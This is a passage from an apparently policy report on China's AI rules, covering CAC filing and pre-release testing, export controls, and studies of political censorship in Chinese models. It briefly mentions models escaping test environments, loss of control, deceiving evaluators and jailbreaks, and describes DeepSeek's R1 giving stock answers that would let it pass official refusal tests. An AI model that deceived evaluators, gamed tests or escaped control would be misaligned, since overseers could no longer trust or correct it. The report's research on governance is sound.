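The amended Cybersecurity Law ranks far above TC260's guidance but places even fewer demands on developers. The legislature adopted the amendment in October 2025, and its new Article 20 commits the state to support AI research, data and computing power, improve ethical norms, and strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and supervision. The article is in a chapter on how the state supports and promotes cybersecurity. AI Safety in China found no new binding obligation in it for developers and no mention of specific risks such as the use of AI for cyberattacks. The article may have practical value later because, as Legal 500 points out, it gives regulators a statutory basis for further AI rules.

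TC260's guidelines on AI emergencies, published on 22 September 2025, are more concrete. They cover harmful or illegal content, data security failures such as leaks and poisoned training data, and cyberattacks such as tampering with a model. Companies grade incidents on four levels by the importance of the service or data, the business loss and the harm to society. Large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security is an example of the highest level, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data is one level below.

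The guidelines advise companies to set up response teams, hold drills, monitor a model's inputs and outputs, and suspend or retrain it if something goes wrong. They also set out when to report an incident to regulators. AI Safety in China found only brief references in them to AI-driven cyberattacks and none to other dangerous misuse or to loss of control. Under the guidelines' incident categories, a chatbot explaining hacking techniques counts as a content incident. A model breaking out of its developer's test environment is hard to classify, because the cyberattack category mainly covers attacks on AI systems.

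The newsletter still describes the guidelines as a foundation, since the same teams and reporting channels could one day handle more serious incidents. That seems right for a running service, but less so for an accident during training or internal use, because the guidelines are written for companies that already provide a service.

### Xi's speech, AI agents and a new benchmark

Xi gave the subject more political weight in July 2026, when he told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control". A vice foreign minister had said much the same at the UN Security Council in September 2025, but Chinese ministries treat a leader's phrase as a sign of what they can safely base policy on. Within three months, TC260 used nearly identical words in Framework 3.0, as did the commerce ministry in its defence of the export rules. The speech creates no duty for companies,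 and Xi did not say who should keep control or how they would prove it.

Rules for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, come closer to setting out what developers must do. In May 2026 the CAC and other bodies issued guidelines that list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, along with poisoned data and manipulated algorithms. According to The Straits Times, developers must get better at detecting, interrupting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by an agent, while users should keep the final say over its decisions. The guidelines do not set a test that an agent must pass before release.

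The binding rules on AI companions had a more visible effect. ByteDance and Alibaba responded by announcing that they would disable customised agents in Doubao and Qwen, according to China Money Network's *China’s New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026). Qwen users would lose their earlier conversations with the agents. Chinese regulators can therefore make the largest developers withdraw a feature within about three months of issuing a rule. These rules concerned emotional dependence, and regulators have not yet issued comparable ones on self-replication or cyberattack.

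MIIT, the industry ministry, is sponsoring a safety benchmark that could have filled part of this gap. In July 2026 one of the ministry's research centres invited companies and experts to help build a common platform for testing generative AI. The platform will measure content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026). The design covers 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as the 2025 standard.

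The benchmark's methods would improve on that standard, because the centre plans to use stress tests and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards), while developers can pass the standard's tests without facing either. But none of the benchmark's six dimensions is a dangerous capability, such as skill in designing pathogens. The centre was still recruiting partners, and its notice presented the benchmark as optional support for companies' compliance.

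### The planned legislation

A general AI law could give some of these ideas legal force. On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, a deputy department head at the NDRC, the state planning body, said China would speed up "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that he also promised laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, as well as safety standards and ethical norms covering AI's full life cycle. The government's language has become firmer since March, when the justice minister spoke only of speeding up research into such legislation.

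In Wang's remarks, "full life cycle" applies to the standards and ethical norms. If those standards covered training and internal use, they would close a gap in the Interim Measures, which don't cover models until they are available to the public. The standards would be binding only if the authorities made them mandatory, and the 2025 standard is only recommended. Wang gave no timetable.

The ethics review rules that MIIT and nine other agencies issued in spring 2026 already apply to research. But Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* traces them to a 2023 system that gives institutions the main responsibility for reviewing themselves. A lab's own committee is therefore the first to decide whether its training run is acceptable.

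More recent standards work seems to return to familiar harms. On 24 November the State Administration for Market Regulation announced that China and several other countries had drafted an international guideline on the risks of generative AI. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) mentions deepfakes and model "poisoning" as the risks the guideline addresses.

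### From the July talks to the October draft

The export rules began with a much more restrictive idea. In June and early July 2026, commerce ministry officials met Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and others to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) cites three people familiar with the talks, who said the limits could cover both closed and open models, though perhaps only future ones. Officials also raised the possibility of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as national security offences and restricting who may fund Chinese start-ups.

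One motive was fear of American models. Two of the people said officials worried that Anthropic's Mythos, a model for cybersecurity professionals, could exploit flaws in software and that Washington might use it against China. The authorities had also just dealt with Manus, a start-up that developed a popular AI agent in China, moved to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta for about $2 billion. The NDRC blocked the sale in April, and in August Manus announced it would stay independent. In the Nanfengchuang magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, 荣 (2026) credits the case with pushing China towards formal export controls on AI.

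On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of China's catalogue of technologies whose export the state bans or restricts. It would add 40 technologies, 23 in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. Companies could not export banned technologies and would need a licence to export restricted ones. The public could comment until 15 November.

The AI items on the banned list include technology for generating and mutating malicious code, models trained on "core data" (the most sensitive class of national data under Chinese law), and high-performance agents built for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. The restricted list covers AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities, models trained on less sensitive "important data", and certain chip designs. It also covers agents above set levels of performance, for example those that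 can split a task into at least 20 steps with 80 percent accuracy and complete 90 percent of the steps.

### The three tests for large models

The core technology of a large model would become restricted if the model met any one of three tests, as 荣 reports from the draft's annex:

- training took at least 10^26 operations, the individual calculations a computer performs;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
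- its capabilities rank among the top ten in the world.

The size of a model and the computing power used to train it can diverge widely. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters used for each token (a word or piece of a word) times the number of tokens in the training data. Many current models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. A model with 2.5 trillion parameters that uses 50 billion per token and trains on 30 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10^24 operations. That is less than a tenth of the compute threshold, but the model would still be restricted because of its size. A far smaller model, with 400 billion parameters, would need 1.2 × 10^26 operations if it used all of them for each token and trained on 50 trillion tokens, so it would be restricted because of its training compute.

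荣 lists Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 as models above 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, but 荣 counts it among the top ten. That third test is the least stable because a model can pass or fail it without changing. When Artificial Analysis revised its index in October, no Chinese model was left in the top ten. The result would also depend heavily on which ranking officials chose.

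### What the draft leaves open

The commerce ministry counts a transfer as an export if the restricted technology itself moves from China to another country. Foreigners who use a Chinese model through an app, a website or an API receive only its answers, while the parameters stay on the developer's servers. Xinhua's report of the ministry's explanation lists all three as outside the controls, along with online business software and lightweight versions that run on a user's own device. Installing a restricted model on computers abroad would count as an export. A company that used its own overseas cloud could get an automatic licence, because the ministry considers the risk there relatively controllable.

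Open-weight models benefit from two provisions. Technology that is already public, through an open-source release or an academic paper, falls outside the catalogue. A new open-source release counts as an export, but it qualifies for an automatic licence that the ministry describes as almost immediate. Kimi K3, one of the largest models in the world, could therefore stay online for anyone to download. 荣 notes that ERNIE 5.0, a closed model, could not use the exemption for public technology.

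These exemptions make the draft far milder than the ideas in the July talks. Companies seem to have influenced it. In a commentary carried in 上游新闻's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to the state broadcaster, quotes a lawyer who took part in the consultations. Officials adjusted the technical thresholds over several months, and she said the published text reflected many of the companies' concerns. The CAC had softened its generative AI rules in a similar way in 2023.

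### The duty to register

One part of the October package took effect before the catalogue was final. Since 16 October, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) has required anyone exporting a listed technology to register the export first on the commerce ministry's online platform. The requirement also covers exports that had begun but were not complete by that date, and it lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect.

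Companies must register if they transfer ownership of a technology abroad, license it for use there, or come under the control of a foreign owner. The ministry can add other cases by notice. The form mainly covers the two parties, the destination, the technology and its purpose, and the expected value of the deal. The announcement includes no penalty for failing to register, although the authorities can punish illegal technology exports under the trade laws behind it. According to The Straits Times, officials had already investigated possible export-control breaches by Manus and other start-ups that moved abroad.

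Registration does not seem to have delayed releases much. Yuyuan Tantian reported within a week that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing. If that is accurate, the commerce ministry now learns of some open-weight releases in advance, which the Interim Measures never clearly required. The ministry could use that notice to ask how the developer had tested the model, but test results are not among the main items on the form.

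### Is a rule on who may receive a model a safety rule?

The commerce ministry defended the draft partly on safety grounds. Its spokesperson said terrorists or other hostile groups might use AI-generated malicious code against critical systems, and that controls would prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. Controls on weapons materials rest on similar reasoning, that if fewer people can obtain a dangerous technology, fewer can misuse it. The argument is sound for malicious-code tools because they are designed to cause harm.

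It is much weaker for large models. A developer with an unpublished model above the thresholds would need a licence to install it for one foreign customer, but could publish the parameters for everyone almost at once. A criminal could use the downloaded model or, if the safeguards failed, the API. A Chinese user would face no new obstacle. A model can also escape its operators' control inside the lab that trained it, before any export.

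In Ifeng's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the ministry's spokesperson promised to remove technologies from the catalogue promptly once they are outdated or no longer advanced. That makes sense for protecting a commercial or strategic lead, but not for limiting catastrophic risk, because a model that can help someone make a pathogen stays just as dangerous after better models appear.

Yuyuan Tantian offers a different defence, based more on openness than on control. The commentary argues that training a top model takes tens of thousands of chips but testing one costs much less, so open weights allow many research institutes and governments to find and reproduce safety problems. Outside testers do make good use of open models, but only after release, when the weights can no longer be recalled. The draft does not require anyone to test models beforehand.

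An export control can work as a safety rule if the government makes access depend on safeguards. In June 2026 the American government barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, and it lifted the controls on Fable after new safeguards were in place. China's licensing system could work the same way for restricted models. But as drafted, its tests for large models measure size, computing power and rank, and officials would not have to assess what an attacker could do with a model. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations, but uses it to help determine which developers must publish safety information.

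### Legal force compared

The table includes the Interim Measures and the 2025 standard for comparison. Its third column covers duties that apply before a developer trains or releases a model.

| Instrument | Catastrophic risk named | Duty before training or release | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures, 2023 | None | Assess and file public-opinion services | Warning, correction order or suspension; others under existing laws |
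| GB/T 45654-2025 | None | Recommended data checks and tests on 31 risks, used for filing | None of its own |
| Emergency-response guidelines, 2025 | Cyberattack techniques, as harmful content | None; advice on incidents in services | None |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 | None | None; commitments by the state | None for developers |
| Guidelines on AI agents, May 2026 | "Operational loss of control" | Improve means of detecting and stopping improper behaviour; no release test | None known |
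| Xi's speech, July 2026 | Loss of human control | None | None |
| MIIT-backed benchmark, announced July 2026 | None | None; still in development | None |
| Safety Governance Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Loss of control, recursive self-improvement, deception of evaluators, autonomous cyberattack | Advice only | None |
| Export registration, since 16 October 2026 | Misuse and loss of control, in the ministry's explanation | Register before sending listed technology abroad | None stated in the announcement |
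| Draft export catalogue, October 2026 | The same | Licence for restricted technology, automatic for open-source releases; ban on some items | Under trade law, once in force |
| Planned AI law and life-cycle standards | Not yet known | Not yet known | Not yet known |

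## How filing and pre-release testing work in practice

Companies and their lawyers say that officials log in to unreleased chatbots and send developers away to retrain them, although Article 17 of the Interim Measures, the legal basis for filing, does not provide for this. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by the pseudonymous Bit Wise, gives the most detailed account. It draws on interviews between April and June 2024 with several Chinese lawyers who had guided AI companies through filing. The lawyers contradicted each other on some points, and they described a procedure so informal that one company's experience might not match another's three months later. Later press reports, academic work and official notices support the outline of their account, but most of the detail still comes from those interviews.

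### Two filings for one chatbot

A company that wants to open a chatbot to the Chinese public usually starts with the algorithm filing, which it completes online. According to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026), the company uploads its business licence, identity documents for its legal representative and the employee responsible for the algorithm, and a signed letter of commitment. It also describes the data, the model's design and the product, including the number of monthly users and the protections for minors, and fills in a self-assessment report. The CAC has seven templates for this report, two of them for generative AI: one for companies that serve the public and one for companies that supply the technology to other businesses. According to Sheehan's *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, the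 CAC also asks in its user manual for a list of all the open-source and "self-built" datasets behind the algorithm.

Officials check these papers mainly for completeness. The lawyers told Bit Wise that this stage is largely a formality, and many products never go beyond it.

A public chatbot also needs the large-model filing, and lawyers call the combination a "dual registration system". Some said the company applies for the second filing on its own initiative, while others said it waits for the CAC to ask. In 2024 the CAC did not use a separate name for the procedure. Lawyers at first called it "security assessment 2.0", after a 2018 procedure for new technologies that also involved the police. The CAC now runs the large-model filing alone. One lawyer explained that practice had started first and formal law-making might follow. When Pi and colleagues studied the system, they still found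 no explicit legal basis for the part that companies do offline with local officials.

The company adds five attachments for the second filing: a longer security self-assessment, the model's service agreement, its data annotation rules, its list of blocked keywords and its bank of test questions. A developer that has worked through the 2025 standard will already have most of these ready.

### Test accounts and repeated rounds

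The company then creates test accounts so that the CAC's provincial office can use the model before the public does. Some of Bit Wise's sources said provincial officials run the tests, while others said the province only forwards the documents to Beijing. Both may be true in different provinces. Some lawyers also said the CAC had outsourced testing to agencies they could not name.

If officials dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and submits it again, sometimes several times. In July 2024 the Financial Times published accounts from company insiders, which the linguistics blog Language Log quotes at length in *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou said that a special CAC team carried out the audit in a conference room at the company's office. The company failed the first time without a clear reason, asked its peers what might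 have gone wrong, and passed on the second attempt. The employee said the work took months and described it as "a bit of guessing and adjusting". The newspaper named ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and the start-up 01.AI among the companies that had to take part.

These interviews are independent of Bit Wise's and were with developers instead of lawyers, which makes it fairly secure to conclude that officials test models before release and hold some back.

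Once regulators are satisfied, the provincial office announces the filing, and the central CAC later adds the service to a national list. The entry gives little more than the service's name, the company's name and a filing number. The company must show the model's name and that number prominently in the product or on its details page. Pi and colleagues report that some app stores ask for an algorithm registration number before they list a new app, so a company that skips the procedure may also lose its main route to phone users.

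Contact with the regulator continues after launch. Bit Wise compared it to the CAC's long-standing relationship with online platforms, in which officials and companies talk regularly about content. If the information they filed changes, companies must also report the change within ten working days.

It is less clear what happens when a lab replaces the model behind a chatbot it has already filed, which matters because the labs compete through frequent upgrades. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek*, an analysis of the registry up to April 2025, found only three entries each for DeepSeek and Moonshot across both kinds of filing, though DeepSeek had released many more models than that. In September and October 2026, the CAC announced a change to only one filing, and 1,245 services were on the list by the end of October. Either most upgrades do not count as changes, or the CAC deals with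 them privately. Either way, the public record does not show that officials test each new frontier model as they tested the first version of the service.

### The lighter route

A company that builds a product on someone else's filed model, for example through an API, can avoid most of this by registering the product with the local CAC office (登记, *dengji*) instead of completing a national filing (备案, *bei'an*). English-language reports often use "registration" for both, which has caused some of the confusion about how strict the system is.

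| | Algorithm filing | Large-model filing | Local registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical product | Recommendation feed; first step for a chatbot | Public chatbot with its own model | App that calls a model already on the CAC's list |
| Main papers | Company and product details, self-assessment | The same, plus five attachments | Lighter than a filing |
| What officials do | Check the papers online | Test the model and ask for changes | Keep a record, with no full review beforehand |
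| Who handles it | The CAC's online system | Provincial office, then the central CAC | Local office |

Local registration, the lighter route, makes sense if the underlying model has already passed. But a company can change a model's behaviour with its own instructions, documents and tools, and registration gives officials much less chance to see the result before users do.

### What officials look for

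The CAC has not published what its testers ask. All the insiders Bit Wise spoke to expected "content security" to come first. The Financial Times' sources described officials asking a model batches of questions, many about politically sensitive subjects and Xi Jinping. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) also reported that specialised CAC teams concentrate on how often a model responds appropriately to political questions. None of these accounts mentions a test of whether a model could help with a pathogen or a cyberattack. Officials may run such tests that nobody has described, but companies that prepare for an audit by asking their peers would probably have heard of them.

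Officials want far more test questions than the written minimums. The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2024, in a passage reproduced in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*, that the CAC required 20,000 to 70,000 general test questions and another 5,000 to 10,000 that the model should refuse, about half of them political. The 2025 standard sets minimums of 2,000 general questions and 500 questions to refuse, so the reported figures are at least ten times as high.

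With a longer list, the developer must cover many more phrasings of each forbidden subject, though the pass mark stays the same. Officials often apply higher pass marks in their own tests but don't publish them, so developers have good reason to aim higher than they may need to.

Officials also count unnecessary refusals. Consultants who help companies through the process told the Financial Times that the CAC had limited how many questions a model may decline during the agency's tests. The newspaper reported a limit of 5 percent of all questions, but in the written rules that figure applies only to the bank of questions a model should answer. It is unknown whether the testers also apply it only to those questions.

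Officials may struggle to check the other material they collect. Sheehan cites a Wall Street Journal report of an early meeting about recommendation algorithms at which CAC officials showed so little technical understanding that ByteDance's representatives resorted to metaphors. The special team of 2024 suggests the agency has learned since then. Still, checking a description of a chatbot's training data takes much more expertise than asking it about Xi. Pi and colleagues, who worked mainly from public documents and could not watch officials at work, doubt that the authorities can fully verify the technical documents they receive.

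### What has changed since the interviews

Much of the later evidence confirms the 2024 picture. Woo (2025) wrote in the Wall Street Journal article *Beijing Worries AI Threatens Party Rule* that chatbots must pass an ideological test before going public, under rules that Beijing worked out with AI companies and formalised in November 2025. Pi and colleagues describe repeated consultation and testing as a normal part of filing a large model.

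Filing has become faster, at least in Beijing. The lawyers had said in 2024 that the CAC was struggling with the volume of filings and was considering a full review only for high-risk models. That August its head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to improve the filing process and lower companies' costs. In February 2026 Beijing officials announced that they had introduced one-on-one guidance for companies and cut the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). This is the city's own figure, and it is unclear when the two months begin. They may not include the time a company spends preparing its question banks, which could be three months.

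The CAC has also extended filing to products that barely existed in 2024. Since July 2026 it has separately announced services that run on the phone itself instead of on a company's servers, seven that month and three more in September. Their content is harder to regulate because the answers never pass through the company's data centre, where it could correct them. According to a November headline on the business news site Yicai, the filing for Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, now covers tablets and laptops as well. Even a company as large as Apple has to file for each type of device, which suggests that the authorities take the scope of an approval seriously, even if they seem relaxed about new versions of a model.

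### A licence or a registration?

Two specialists on Chinese AI policy have described this system in nearly opposite terms. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, whom Bit Wise quotes, wrote that many AI companies now only had to register their security assessments with local CAC offices "instead of obtaining a license" before launching. She based this on lawyers' observations. Sheehan wrote that regulators had begun to treat registration more like licensing, withholding official acceptance until they were satisfied that a model was safe and secure enough.

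The difference matters because a licence lets the government decide which models are allowed, while registration only informs it that they exist. If Zhang is right, the state has little direct control over which models reach the public, and the claim that Chinese developers face no restraint is partly correct. If Sheehan is right, China already has the kind of pre-release approval that David Sacks warned America against.

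The legal text supports Zhang. Article 17 doesn't require official consent, and *bei'an* systems in China have traditionally just recorded things, from construction projects to the colour of a car. She could also point out that no company formally fails. One of Bit Wise's lawyers said failing isn't really possible, because a company that doesn't pass adjusts its model and tries again.

That last point, though, supports Sheehan's view more than Zhang's. A company that has to keep trying until an official is satisfied can't launch in the meantime, so for the applicant the process works like a licence. The Hangzhou company's experience is hard to reconcile with mere registration. So is Beijing's announcement, because an office that only kept records would not need two months and a personal adviser for each applicant. Pi and colleagues, who were aware of both views, classify the system as pre-market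 approval and write that launching a service without a number is illegal.

Sheehan's description is better for a public chatbot with its own model. Zhang's fits the algorithm filing and the local registration of products built on filed models, which together cover far more products. Her account may also have been closer to some companies' experience when she wrote it, since the procedure varied so much.

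The large-model filing still differs from an ordinary licence, for which the law would normally set out the criteria and require reasons for a refusal. Chinese developers get a detailed standard for assessing their own models but no published criteria for the officials' tests, and at least one developer had to guess why it had failed. This informality also lets officials tighten or relax their demands without changing the rules, and in a city that advertises its number of approved models, they have some reason to help applicants pass.

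### What the registry's numbers show

The CAC's list has grown quickly. It had 302 services at the end of 2024, 238 of them added that year (Digital Policy Alert, *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*). In March 2025 it reached 346, including DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot (China Daily, *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China*, 2025). Another 93 services joined in the next three months, and the companies behind them included the phone and car maker Xiaomi (MLex, *China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules, says Internet regulator*, 2025). Over the whole of 2025, there were 446 new filings (MLex, *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025*, 2026). The list had 988 services by 30 June 2026 (TMTPost, *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案*, 2026) and 1,245 by 31 October, the latest figure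 (Cyberspace Administration of China, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*, 2026).

| Date | Services with a completed large-model filing | Products registered locally | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 64 | Not given | Singer and Sheehan |
| August 2024 | 190 | Not given | Bit Wise |
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 | Digital Policy Alert |
| March 2025 | 346 | 159 | China Daily; second figure calculated from MLex |
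| June 2025 | 439 | 233 | MLex |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 | MLex |
| February 2026 | 796 | 481 | Digital Policy Alert |
| June 2026 | 988 | 598 | TMTPost |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 | Cyberspace Administration of China |

New filings averaged about 20 a month in 2024, 37 in 2025 and 50 in the first ten months of 2026. Local registrations are now growing faster. In September and October 2026, local offices registered 224 products, while 133 services completed the full filing. The workload is also uneven across provinces. *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (Beijing Municipal Government, January 2026) put the capital's share of filed models at 30 percent.

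Other published totals are much higher because they count different things. Pi and colleagues counted 5,822 algorithm filings in November 2025. Trivium China counted 3,739 generative tools in April 2025, including 505 in its category for generative AI services and language models. That 505 equals the 346 filings plus the 159 local registrations in March, so it does not mean that officials had tested 505 models.

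Singer and Sheehan take the rise in filings as a sign that the CAC has become more confident in its ability to control what models say. They suggest it has also relaxed slightly because a chatbot gives each answer to one person, so a slip about Taiwan does less damage than a post that spreads to millions. Both explanations are plausible, but the rise could equally reflect more applicants, better-prepared companies or lower standards. Subsidies may also play a part, since Shenzhen offers up to 1 million yuan (about $140,000) for each registered algorithm.

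Choosing among these explanations would require knowing how many companies applied, how many rounds they went through and how many gave up, but the CAC publishes only successful filings. In May 2024 the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr estimated that China had 305 large models and that about 45 percent had completed filing, which would leave nearly 170 that had not. That gap isn't a failure rate, because academic institutions had developed 60 of the 305 models and may never have meant to release them. If none of those 60 had filed, about 56 percent of the other models had completed filing. Some of the other unfiled models were presumably still waiting or served only businesses.

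The list also doesn't show how much a model changed during filing and testing. A developer that passed immediately gets the same kind of entry as one that retrained its model four times. The second case would be more informative about whether the controls constrain developers, but there is no public record of the retraining.

### Business customers, foreign users and downloads

Companies that sell models only to other businesses face lower hurdles, but they may still have to file their algorithms. The 2023 rules on deep synthesis cover most generative AI. They require technical suppliers as well as public services to file if the service could influence public opinion, as the law firm Han Kun explains in a 2026 guide. Baidu has therefore filed its ERNIE model twice, once for its consumer app and website and once for enterprise products. Technical suppliers account for about a fifth of the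 entries Pi and colleagues counted.

The large-model filing is aimed at products the public can use, but officials seem to read "public" broadly. Industry insiders told Bit Wise that it may include some products meant only for enterprises, so a lab can't be sure that selling only to businesses will exempt it from the tests. Even so, Bit Wise suggested that the difference in burden might push some companies away from consumer products.

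Bit Wise also suggested that companies might launch abroad first while they wait for approval at home. The Interim Measures would allow this because they don't cover services sold only abroad. The lawyers' interviews provide no example of a lab that did so for this reason, and a company might launch abroad first because foreign customers pay more. Still, a frontier model could in principle reach hundreds of millions of people this way before any Chinese official has tested it. The export rules of October 2026 do little to prevent this.

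Downloadable weights are the least settled case. None of the accounts of filing describes officials examining a model's weights before a lab uploads them. The CAC tests a service through an account, with whatever keyword lists and filters the company has placed around the model. A user who downloads the weights gets the model without those lists and filters. Woo reports that much of the censorship vanished when American researchers ran Chinese models on their own computers, and that they concluded developers add a good part of it after training. If so, an approved chatbot can behave quite differently from the open-weight model behind it, and the approval applies only to the chatbot.

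DeepSeek's record fits this reading. Its first algorithm filing appeared in the batch that the CAC published in June 2024, seven months before DeepSeek released the model that made it famous in January 2025. The filing can't have involved a test of that model, which did not yet exist. A lab with a filed chatbot may consult the CAC privately before it publishes new weights, but the registry would not record such contact.

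### Penalties

A service that skips filing risks forced removal, fines and, in extreme cases, criminal charges against the people responsible, according to Pi and colleagues. They report that app stores have removed non-compliant apps on regulators' instructions. One of the two reports they cite, from the state newspaper People's Daily in November 2025, is about apps that broke the rules on labelling AI-generated content, so not all the removals were for failing to file.

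Most official figures on enforcement are campaign totals. Woo cites a statement by the authorities that they removed 960,000 pieces of illegal or harmful AI-generated content in three months of 2025. In April 2026 the CAC opened a much larger campaign, whose targets included unfiled services. In July it announced that the first phase had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and removed over 6 million items, according to the monthly bulletin of the law firm Merits & Tree.

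By the end of June, 988 services and products had completed a large-model filing and 598 had completed a local registration. Those 14,000 products are about nine times the combined total, so unless the CAC counts several products for each entry on its lists, most of the 14,000 had completed neither. This shows that officials do act against products outside the system, and that a great many such products had reached users. The total does not separate missing filings from missing labels or false information, and "dealt with" can mean anything from a warning to closure.

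The totals are weak evidence about frontier labs, which are few and easy to find. Fines are unlikely to worry them much. ByteDance or Alibaba would lose far more if officials withheld a new chatbot's filing number for several months or ordered an existing chatbot offline. Withholding a number produces no penalty notice, because the company is officially still completing its filing.

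## Tests of what Chinese models refuse: political questions and dangerous requests

If the filing system changes how models behave, Chinese models should withhold answers on the political subjects that officials test before launch and be less guarded about pathogens and cyberattacks, which the 2025 standard never mentions. Experiments broadly support this. Chinese models censor far more about Chinese politics than American models do, and most of them give more help with dangerous requests. But the gap on dangerous requests is less consistent than the political gap, and regulation explains it much less well.

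### Questions about Chinese politics

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models. They drew the questions from events that censors had suppressed on social media, from Human Rights Watch reports, and from Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. The Chinese models were 2023 versions of BaiChuan, ChatGLM and Baidu's Ernie Bot, and a 2025 version of DeepSeek. The comparison models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and two versions of Meta's Llama 2. They asked almost every model each question in 100 separate conversations.

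When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. No foreign model refused more than 2.8 percent of the time. DeepSeek also gave completely inaccurate answers about 22 percent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 percent for OpenAI's models. BaiChuan and ChatGLM did no worse than OpenAI's models on this measure. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom the Chinese government imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. Some errors of this kind may come from a lack of training data, because models tend to invent biographies for people who rarely appear in that data.

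Pan and Xu checked whether weak technology could explain the gap between Chinese and foreign models. Thirty of their 145 questions concern less sensitive subjects, such as regulations and historical events that the Chinese public can discuss. A badly trained or overcautious model should do poorly on these too, but the gap was much smaller on these questions. The refusals therefore concentrate on the subjects that Chinese censors care about, with some spillover into other subjects. For example, DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions near it praise Mao Zedong.

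The Interim Measures, which took effect in August 2023, may have made Chinese models refuse more. Of the Chinese models in the study, ChatGLM refused least and was the only one released before that date. Foreign models released before and after it hardly differ in how often they refuse. But ChatGLM is a single model, and Pan and Xu point out that its academic origins could also explain its openness. The questions are also rather old, since Pan and Xu wrote them in June 2023, and three of the four Chinese models date from that year.

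Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, looked for questions that DeepSeek's R1 censors and American models don't. They derived 96 sensitive topics from 1,965 articles that China Digital Times, an independent news organisation, had preserved after they disappeared from the Chinese internet. They then gathered questions on these topics from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o. They discarded every question that any of three American models flagged as unsafe, and kept about 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored.

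Discarding unsafe questions helps keep ordinary safety refusals from being counted as Chinese censorship. The researchers found that OpenAI's o3-mini-high refused about 83 percent of an existing set of 1,156 prompts about the Communist Party, because many of the prompts asked for something harmful as well as political. Anyone who used that set without a comparison model would mistake a Chinese model's safety refusals for censorship.

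The collection's 10,030 prompts are all ones that R1 censored, so they do not show how often it censors political questions in general. R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but it skipped this step on these prompts. It gave a stock statement favourable to China in 97.3 percent of cases and refused openly in the other 2.7 percent. A test that counted only refusals would have missed nearly all of this censorship, which suggests that Pan and Xu's refusal rates understate how much DeepSeek withholds.

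Stock answers also help a developer pass the official tests, which it fails if its model refuses more than 5 percent of ordinary questions about Chinese politics. A model that recites the government's position on Taiwan has neither refused the question nor said anything forbidden. Naseh and colleagues did not examine whether DeepSeek trained R1 with those tests in mind, but R1's behaviour is what a developer doing so would want.

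DeepSeek's censorship tightened soon after R1 made the company famous. China Media Project (2025), a research group that studies Chinese media, tested R1-0528, the May 2025 update, and judged only one answer (2 percent) satisfactory. R1 had done better in January, and most answers were now evasive. In February, DeepSeek's chief executive had attended a symposium that Xi Jinping chaired. The written thresholds for political content barely changed over this period, so closer official attention may explain the tightening better than new written rules.

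A test by the American company NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, is weaker evidence. *Chinese AI Models Register a 60 Percent Fail Rate in NewsGuard Audit* (Lin and Sadeghi, 2025) reports that five chatbots (Ernie, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Qwen and Tencent's Yuanbao) failed to give accurate information 60 percent of the time when asked about false claims that Beijing promotes. NewsGuard counted the statement that Taiwan is part of China among the false claims. Many people would call that a political position, and stating it is different from inventing facts about an election.

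### Trained into the model or added around it

A chatbot's censorship can come from the model's training or from the filters around it, and users often can't tell which. Researchers can separate the two by running the published weights without the company's filters, because any censorship that remains was trained into the model.

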